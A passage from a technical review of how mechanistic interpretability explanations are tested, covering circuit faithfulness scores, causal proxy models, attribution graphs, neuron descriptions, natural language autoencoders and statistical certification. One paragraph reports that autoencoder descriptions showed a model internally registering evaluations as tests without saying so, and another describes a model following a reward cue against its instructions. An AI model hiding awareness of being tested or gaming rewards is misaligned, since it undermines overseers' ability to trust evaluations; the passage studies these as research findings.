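If a circuit is claimed to consist of particular connections, the test should keep only those connections. Many studies use a more lenient test that keeps every outgoing connection of any component the circuit uses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. In one InterpBench network, a circuit listed as 30 connections grew to 587 when researchers kept all the outgoing ones. This was correct because InterpBench defines its circuits by components, but it would be a serious error when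 testing a claim that a circuit consists of 30 particular connections.

### Higher scores for worse circuits

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the better circuit gets the higher score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October 2026, tests this on pairs of circuits of exactly the same size, because a larger circuit usually reproduces more of the model's behaviour anyway.

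Each circuit gets two scores. Faithfulness, $F$, measures how close the circuit's output distribution is to the full model's, using KL divergence with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The behavioural score, $Q$, is the share of answers that match the full model's on 100 other prompts. (For the Greater-Than task, it is the share of completions with a later year.) If $B$ is the circuit with the better behaviour and $W$ the one with the worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when

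$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

The paper attributes many of these reversals to *context distortion*. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it inputs that never occur in the intact network. One circuit may look more faithful than another because it tolerates these inputs better, even if it is not a better account of the model.

The researchers first created circuits without a discovery method, by taking known circuits for 14 tasks and swapping some components for others while keeping the size the same. Four of the tasks use ordinary trained models, and ten come from InterpBench. Faithfulness scores misranked some pairs of edited circuits in every task, even with resample ablation. For Greater-Than, they misranked 4.4% of pairs with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation, which is no better than chance.

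They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for the four tasks in ordinary models.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

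Scoring by logit difference or by probability instead of KL divergence gave similar overall rates with resampling, 16.4% and 17.6% compared with 18.0%.

To test whether context distortion caused the misrankings, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits whose behavioural scores differed by at least half a percentage point. They restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model and checked whether faithfulness then favoured the better circuit. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random sets of signals, ranging in size from about 80% of the groups of excluded connections down to about 5%. In 96 pairs, at least one set reversed the ranking and did so again on separate prompts. In 60 pairs, one of the smallest sets was enough, typically with 17 connections.

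### Is the worse circuit really worse?

The behavioural score also comes from ablation. The researchers test a circuit's answers by replacing everything outside it with values from other prompts, so context distortion also affects $Q$. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

The standard for "better" uses resampling, so a faithfulness score that also uses resampling has an advantage over one that uses zeros. The higher rates under zero ablation therefore show that the two kinds of ablation often disagree, but not that zero ablation is at fault, since a standard based on zeros might have made resampling look bad.

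When both scores use resampling, it introduces the same kind of distortion into each. The scores still use separate sets of prompts and measure different things. KL divergence and answer agreement can give different verdicts even when neither is faulty. For example, if the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%, a circuit that reverses those probabilities changes the top answer, but the KL divergence stays close to zero.

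| | Mary | John | KL divergence | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 51% | 49% | 0 | Yes |
| Circuit 1 | 49% | 51% | 0.0008 | No |
| Circuit 2 | 95% | 5% | 0.80 | Yes |

Circuit 1 is almost a perfect copy of the model but gives the other answer, while circuit 2 gives the model's answer with far too much confidence. Circuit 1 scores better on faithfulness. The paper's definition counts this as a misranking, though most researchers would probably also choose circuit 1. The paper mentions that the two measures can rank circuits differently in this way, but doesn't separate such cases from real errors.

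Many of the misranked pairs are also nearly tied. Among circuits from discovery methods, with resampling, following the faithfulness score typically lost 0.67 percentage points. Each circuit answers 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. With another 100 prompts, the worse circuit might easily come out ahead. The loss was five points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs.

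The large failures are harder to dismiss. With zero ablation, when two Greater-Than circuits were misranked, the one with the higher faithfulness score was worse by an average of 25.5 points. In one InterpBench network, 72% of the edited circuits scored higher than the circuit its designers built in, although those edited circuits matched the model's answers 61 points less often on average. We know the built-in circuit is right without relying on $Q$. But InterpBench trains its networks to tolerate swapped values, not zeros, and zero ablation also removes any constants that come from outside the circuit, so it was likely to do badly there.

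The restoration experiment is suggestive, but it lacks a control because the researchers didn't apply the same search to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If 50 random attempts would also reverse most of those, the 96 reversals would show only that close rankings are easy to reverse. The researchers also didn't recompute the behavioural score after restoring the signals, so we don't know whether restoration brought the two measures into agreement or only changed one of them. The 60 cases that needed only a small restoration are the best evidence that a few incoming signals can change which circuit ranks higher.

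A small difference in faithfulness between two circuits of the same size is a poor reason to choose one over the other, especially if a different replacement value reverses it. It also helps to check how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model. The published IOI circuit agreed with the full model on 99% of answers, but the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed on only 34%, and circuits from ACDC and the learned mask did slightly better on average.

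### What a sound scorecard contains

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the six scores that their software, CircuitKIT, reports instead of a single figure:

- *Causal patching* keeps the circuit and patches the remainder with corrupted values.
- *Ablation* keeps the circuit and replaces the remainder with zeros or averages, with a separate result for each.
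- *Stability* repeats the search on new samples of the data and measures how much the circuits overlap.
- *Robustness* repeats the patching test on reworded prompts and on other kinds of corruption.
- *Baseline comparison* scores random circuits of the same size, and circuits chosen by the size of their weights.
- *Generalisation* tests the circuit on a related task without a new search.

The software reports negative scores unchanged. It marks a score as invalid when the clean and corrupted runs are too similar to divide by their difference.

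Some of these scores can mislead unless they are reported with others. If random circuits recover 10% of the behaviour on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a proposed circuit that recovers 40% is six standard deviations above the random average but still misses 60% of the behaviour. Similarly, the generalisation score divides faithfulness on the new task by faithfulness on the original one, so a circuit that recovers only 30% on both gets a perfect score of 1.

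More importantly, none of the six scores measures the effect of removing the circuit. If either of two nodes is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit with only one of them would score perfectly on causal patching, and none of the other five scores is designed to reveal the omission. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' kill score fills this gap by measuring the damage that removal does. Their net score, described earlier, measures how specific that damage is to the task. It caps the kill on the main task at 1 and counts any improvement on another task as zero. If removing a circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2 on three others, the net score is 0.9 − (0.5 + 0.1 + 0)/3 = 0.7.

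Vaidyanathan and colleagues also object to how benchmarks combine scores across circuit sizes. The usual summaries give the step from 1% to 2% of the network the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, by which point almost any ranking of components has recovered the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead use a logarithmic scale for size, which gives small circuits more weight.

All these scores measure how well the circuit's components were chosen. An explanation also covers what the components do, and we can test that by using it to predict something new. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 avoids whichever name occurs twice, repeating the right name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence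 repeated the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so the result supports the general idea more than the details.

A scorecard that covers these points would include the following.

| What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about components or connections, the token positions, the replacement values and the order of averaging | Scores that aren't comparable |
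| The circuit with the remainder replaced, in at least two ways and at several sizes, including the spread across prompts | Missing parts, and errors that cancel on average |
| The network with the circuit removed, on this task and on others | Missed backups, and general-purpose components |
| The circuit and the network after the same partial damage | Redundancy that the circuit leaves out |
| Random circuits of the same size | Scores that almost any circuit would get |
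| Answer agreement as well as KL divergence or logit difference | Rankings that depend on the measure |
| New samples, reworded prompts and predicted failures | Circuits that fit only the original prompts |

Researchers shouldn't average these results into one number. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour perfectly but does no damage when removed would score 1 and 0, which gives the same average as a circuit that scores 0.5 on both. The first circuit probably leaves out a backup, while the second may lack parts that the behaviour needs, so the researcher would have to look for different things.

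## Testing explanations that are separate models or sentences

A circuit consists of the target's own components, so researchers can test it by replacing parts of the target. A second model or a sentence shares no components with the target, so a researcher first has to decide which change to the target corresponds to which change in the explanation. For a short algorithm, the state and intervention maps specify this correspondence.

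### A second model trained on edited inputs

Suppose a classifier gives a restaurant review two stars, and we want to know how much the complaint about the service affected the rating. We could run the classifier on a version that praises the service instead, but someone would have to write that version. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to predict the classifier's output for such a version.

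The second model, called a causal proxy model, learns to copy the target's output on ordinary reviews. It also trains on pairs of an original review and a version that someone has edited to change one concept, such as the service. For each pair, the proxy receives the original review and a signal about the change, and learns to produce the target's output for the edited version.

In one version, the signal is an extra token meaning "service: positive". The other version uses an interchange intervention:

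1. The researchers reserve part of the proxy's hidden state for service. With BERT as the target, this is 192 numbers in one layer.
2. They run the proxy on some other review that praises the service, and save those numbers.
3. They run the proxy on the original review with the saved numbers copied in.
4. They adjust the proxy's weights to bring its output closer to the target's output on the edited review.

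With $\mathcal{N}$ for the target, $\mathcal{P}$ for the proxy, $x$ for the original review, $\tilde{x}$ for the edited one and $s$ for the other review, training minimises

$$\text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}),\; \mathcal{P}_{H \leftarrow H(s)}(x)\big),$$

where CE measures how far apart the two outputs are and $H$ is the reserved part of the hidden state. The copied numbers are the proxy's only information about the change, so training pushes everything relevant about service into them.

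Wu and colleagues tested the proxies on a dataset of 2,299 restaurant reviews and their edited versions. For each pair, they compared the real change in the target's output scores with the change the proxy predicted. With BERT as the target, the best earlier method had an average error of 0.74, and both versions of the proxy had 0.45. An older method given the same edited reviews as extra training data still had an error of 0.73, so most of the gain probably came from learning to imitate the target's outputs on the edited reviews.

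This is good evidence about how the target would respond to a different review, but it doesn't show where the target represents service. The swap happens inside the proxy, in a location that the researchers chose and trained to hold the concept, and the target may have no such location.

Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by using the proxy in place of the target, so that the explanation describes the model in use. The proxies were about as accurate as the classifiers they copied. When the target was GPT-2, the swapping version also predicted its own responses better than GPT-2's, with an error of 0.36 compared with 0.41. However, the concepts weren't perfectly separated. In one review, "delicious" contributed to the score through the numbers reserved for service.

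### Substitute models and attribution graphs

A causal proxy model needs a list of concepts in advance. Another approach replaces parts of the target with more readable parts and looks for concepts afterwards. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored one such replacement, the transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these units features and label them by looking at the text that activates them.

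*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the MLPs' outputs and penalises it for using many features.

When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced every MLP, the top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy predictions and ones the original got wrong. Even so, a substitute whose top prediction differs half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

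Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local substitute for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling of the residual stream at their values from the original run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder is wrong. If an MLP's real output is 5 and the transcoder produces 4, the error term is 1. The local substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

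This match is not evidence that the features are right. If the transcoder had produced 0, an error term of 5 would have made the match just as exact. Nothing in the substitute causes the error terms, so the substitute can't explain any information they carry.

The explanation is an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the connection contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the "say Austin" feature. Freezing the attention patterns makes these contributions add up, but the graph then can't explain why an attention head moved information from one word to another.

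For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to a feature for "DAG". "National" seems to have little influence, possibly because it acts mainly by changing where the heads attend. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers prune the graph. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%.

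### Perturbing a feature in both models

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers can test it by making matching changes in the substitute and the original. In the substitute, they change a feature's activation and record how later features and the output respond, as a prediction for the original. In the original, they add or subtract the same feature's direction and let the later layers recompute. They then use the transcoder to compute the later features from the original's activations, and compare these features and the output with the prediction.

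Ameisen and colleagues report that such experiments were "generally qualitatively consistent" with their graphs, with some deviations. Qualitative agreement is useful but weaker than predicting the size of each effect.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an example from a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included a "Texas" feature leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features belonged to the transcoder, but the answer came from the original model, so a seriously wrong graph would probably have predicted an effect that didn't appear.

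A substitute can still pass such a test while skipping a step. Suppose one MLP copies an input $x$ to an internal value $m$, and a later MLP copies $m$ to the output $y$. A faithful transcoder would use one feature for each step, but a cross-layer transcoder could use a single feature that reads $x$ and writes both $m$ and $y$.

| Test | y in the original | y in the one-feature substitute |
|---|---|---|
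| x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, feature switched off | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, m set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

The substitute's output matches the original's on every input, so no error term reveals the problem. In the third row, switching off the feature in the substitute corresponds to removing its contribution to $m$ in the original, and the outputs still match. In the last row, the original is changed in the same way, but the feature stays on in the substitute. Only this test shows that the substitute is missing the step from $m$ to $y$, so a researcher who perturbs only the features in the graph would not find the error.

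The training penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues would favour this shortcut. For each feature, it multiplies the activation by the total length of the output weights and a scaling constant, then takes the hyperbolic tangent. If the activation, the scaling constant and the weight each copy needs are all 1, the penalty is 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 for two separate features and tanh(√2) = 0.89 for the shared one. Transcoders trained on each layer separately can't use this shortcut because their features write to only one layer, but they matched the original model's predictions less often.

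### Descriptions of neurons

A sentence is harder to test than a model because it doesn't produce outputs. The researcher has to turn it into predictions first. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activations and comparing the guesses with the real ones.

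Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, first checked 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions by observation. The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons matched the descriptions. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate on an example containing "Thursday".

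The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten text samples, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one sample in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random samples contains it is about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score.

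Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons caused the behaviour that their descriptions suggested. A model given "The year after 2023 is" should answer "2024". If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They scored these swaps by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Researchers swapped groups of neurons on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and compared three ways of choosing the groups. On most tasks, though not for numbers, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words had much larger effects than either of the other groups, so the swaps could detect important neurons.

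This result counts heavily against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions are false, because a neuron can respond to years without being the part that determines the next year. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron reliably changed the answer, as we'd expect if many neurons together determine it.

Vague wording makes these tests harder to interpret. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. A researcher has to settle such questions before the test, or almost any result can count as a success.

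### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write such descriptions without human labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation from one layer and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone.

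Training rewards both parts for making the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to the original $h$. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

Always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$, scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

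The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. They imagine a description with one clause that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another that claims the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first clause, in which case deleting the second wouldn't lower the score. Replacing the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class wouldn't lower it either, provided that the reconstructor still produced the same activation.

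We therefore can't use the score to determine whether the second clause is true. We could test it with an intervention, because the two claims predict different results. Disrupting the state should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly if the first claim is right, and change how it responds to readers of different classes if the second is right.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the summer of 2026, makes this argument with an experiment. It trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

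| Starting descriptions | FVE after training | Claims about the text judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well, although almost nothing in its summaries was true. It may have relied on the few accurate details, since the summaries usually quoted the text's final word correctly. Another NLA that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67.

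Training does remove some useless statements. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, the verbaliser stopped writing it within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. A false statement can still help with this if it varies with the text.

This experiment used one small model, and each NLA had its own reconstructor, which could learn to interpret the errors of that NLA's verbaliser. It therefore doesn't show that a single reconstructor would give true and false descriptions the same score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that it wouldn't, since deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

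That difference was noisy, and false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right activation, because true statements about a text are usually closer than false ones. Also, all the deleted claims were about the text rather than what the model was doing with it.

### Editing a description to test it

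The best reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and test them by other methods in addition to the reconstruction score, and the reconstructor makes one kind of test easy.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the second line began, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, changing related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added a scaled version of the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

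That edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change to its activation.

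These results show that the reconstructor can turn a change in meaning into a change in behaviour. They don't fully verify the original description, because adding information about a penalty might change the answer even if the activation had contained nothing about a reward. A more direct test would be to remove the supposed reward information and check whether the model returns to odd numbers. Even that wouldn't show whether the information was a belief about rewards or just a record of the instructions, an ambiguity that Šekrst and Geld point out.

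The same problem affects an important use of NLAs, which is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations referred to testing in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned testing in its own output. Making prompts more realistic generally reduced these references. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model has an internal state that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but argue that this state might track artificial wording or benchmark formatting rather than a suspicion of being tested. Genuine user requests written in a benchmark's format would help to separate these explanations.

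The two sides largely agree on what to do. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and marking the explanatory part as unverified until it passes an intervention test. They suggest editing the claim and steering the model with the resulting change in the reconstruction, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim.

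### A model's explanation of its own answer

People also ask models to explain their own answers. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asks what evidence would show that such an explanation draws on the cause of the answer, rather than being a plausible story the model makes up afterwards.

In the experiments, a sentence before each multiple-choice question says that an expert chose a particular option, which is always wrong. Three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this sentence than without it. When asked why, they mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of explanations.

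The cue could influence an explanation without appearing in it, so the low rate is not conclusive. Eftekharizadeh examines the models' internals and pairs three common kinds of evidence with controls that remove the cue's identity.

| Apparent evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for much of the cue's effect | Random components of the same kind in the same layers | The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect, below the required 2 |
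| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes its next-word predictions | Activations from a run with a different cue | Almost the same change, 0.189 compared with 0.194 |
| Removing a direction that predicts the cue changes those predictions | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels | In Llama-3.2-3B, 61–76% of the original effect |

In the last result, most of the effect of removing the direction didn't depend on which option the expert had chosen. Only the scrambled labels showed this. Without them, the result would have been easy to misinterpret, because the direction predicted differences between cues almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.95) and removing it had a larger effect than removing a random direction with a similar spread of activations. The effect was also only 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the cue itself.

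Eftekharizadeh set the criteria for passing before looking at the final test data. The effect had to be distinguishable from zero, and the control's effect had to be both small and clearly less than half as large. None of the three models passed. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value with its value under a different cue.

That pass is weak evidence, because the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random control did. Two directions of the same length can still produce edits of different sizes, because the size also depends on the activations being edited. In addition, changing the cue changed both which option the expert had chosen and whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain.

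A failed test doesn't show that the explanation ignores the cue. The model may encode the cue non-linearly, or use it at a position the experiment didn't test. Eftekharizadeh therefore describes a failed test as "not established". The standard can show that a result is poor evidence for a claim about self-explanation, but it can't prove the claim false.

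## Running enough interventions and reporting the uncertainty

Researchers usually estimate an interventional score from a sample of runs, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that papers typically report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a single figure, although it comes from a limited sample of swaps and often from a partly random search. Researchers can easily add a margin of error once they have specified exactly what the score averages over.

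### What the average covers

Asiaee writes every interventional score in the same form:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is the score from one run, between 0 and 1. For IIA, $Y$ is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

The choice of interventions can greatly affect how faithful an explanation appears. Asiaee trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and simplified it by keeping only the 256 neurons whose activations varied most in a 512-neuron layer. Each test swapped in values from another image for some of these neurons, in both the full and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only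 68.9% when the chance was 50%. So we can't say how faithful the simplified network is without giving the swap rate.

The scoring rule also affects the result. The margin of error used here requires scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee sets recovery scores below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. If two prompts have recoveries of 1.5 and 0.5, this lowers their average from 1 to 0.75.

### How many runs

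Suppose the runs are independent and the researcher fixes their number, $n$, in advance. The average will then be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. The formula gives 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, so the researcher needs 738 runs. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 1,060 runs, but narrowing the margin to ±0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445.

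Researchers can easily overlook whether their interventions are independent. A researcher who tries 738 interventions on the same ten prompts learns much more about those prompts than about the task.

### Checking the results along the way

Most people check their results partway through, for example after 100 runs, then stop if the score looks good and otherwise continue. This invalidates the confidence interval because each check is another chance to mistake a random fluctuation for a finding.

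Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe how repeated checking produces false positives when companies compare two versions of a web page. If the versions are identical but an analyst keeps checking until the difference is significant at the 5% level, a "significant" difference is certain to appear eventually, given enough visitors. Even with 10,000 observations, the false-positive rate can be more than twice the intended 5%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same problem in 1,000 simulated surveys with checks after every ten respondents. A method designed for repeated checking kept false positives below 5%.

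A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any point for any reason. One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% chance of error among the runs, giving run $n$ a share of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, where $\delta = 0.05$. The first interval gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. This makes the intervals wider. After 738 runs the margin is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 runs. Better constructions widen the intervals less. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives one that stays within twice the width of an ordinary interval over a very wide range of sample sizes.

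Asiaee also uses a method from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). It tests a possible true score, such as 0.9, with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + \lambda(Y - 0.9)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true score is 0.9, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the true score isn't 0.9.

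If every run scores 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the money grows by 5% with each run and passes $20 after 62 runs. Asiaee's version starts with smaller bets and takes 64. Dividing up the error takes 889 runs to reach the same conclusion, because its margin depends only on the number of runs, not on how consistent the scores are. Asiaee also tested whether the betting intervals remain valid under repeated checking. In 500 simulated evaluations with a check after every ten runs, the 95% intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

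### Certifying the IOI heads

Asiaee then applied both methods to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Each run restored the clean activations of a set of heads while the model processed a corrupted prompt. The table shows how many runs it took to establish, at 95% confidence, that the average recovery was above a threshold. Asiaee stopped at 2,000 runs.

| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Above 0.90, dividing up the error | Above 0.90, betting | Above 0.95, betting |
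|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The reduction is large enough to make certification practical on models that take a lot of compute to run. The recovery scores are less informative. Three heads score almost as well as thirteen, but those three are Name Mover Heads, whose clean activations already contain what earlier heads computed.

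A researcher who has seen some failures may want to test similar interventions more often, which is valid if the researcher reweights the results. Suppose an explanation fails on one kind of swap, which makes up 10% of the intended tests, and passes all the others, so its true score is 0.9. If the researcher draws that kind half the time, the raw average falls to 0.5. Giving each failure a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each pass a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 brings the average back to 0.9.

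Looking for failures in this way took more runs than ordinary random sampling in Asiaee's experiments. A sampler that learned from past failures needed a median of 118 runs to show that one poor explanation scored below 0.70, compared with 88 for random sampling. It needed 3,800 runs to show that a good explanation scored above 0.90, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. Each comparison was repeated only five times, so these figures are rough.

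### Reporting the best of many

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a BERT model that has random weights. Some of the many measurements of its activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5% significance level.

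*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that if no effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 64% with 20 independent tests and over 99% with 100. The highest score is also misleading. If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had an effect, and each measurement had the same random error, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Measuring the top-scoring head again on new prompts removes this bias.

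The simplest way to control false positives is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For a margin of 0.05 on every head in GPT-2 small, this raises the number of runs per head from 738 to 1,732. Testing all 32,491 edges would take 2,816 runs per edge. The correction therefore adds fairly few runs per candidate, and most of the total comes from the number of candidates.

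A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) selects 129 features with this rate limited to 10%. On average, at most about 13 of them should be false positives, though any one study could have more. The method tests whether features are associated with labels in the data, so it can produce a shortlist, but researchers still have to test those features by intervening on them.

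Comparing the network with randomised copies of itself is the only way to remove effects that also appear in random networks, such as those found with the sentiment probes, and correcting for multiple tests does not remove them. Twenty copies are enough for a result at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

### Comparing rivals on the same interventions

Some interventions are harder than others, so if two explanations are tested on different ones, luck can decide which scores higher. Suppose explanation A passes 900 of 1,000 tests and explanation B passes 880. If each was given a different set of tests, the gap of 0.020 has a standard error of about 0.014, which is inconclusive. Now suppose both were given the same tests and their results differed on only 20, all of which A passed. The standard error of the gap falls to about 0.004.

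Asiaee compared two simplified MNIST networks this way, one made by merging neurons and the other by removing them at random. Their scores differed by 0.033. With the method that divides up the error, the margin of error was 0.067, so the difference could have been due to chance. The betting method reduced the margin to 0.016, enough to show that merging was better.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

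A margin of error doesn't tell us what score a circuit should reach. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence* asks whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The test allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
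- *Independence* asks whether the circuit contains the whole mechanism. After its removal, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
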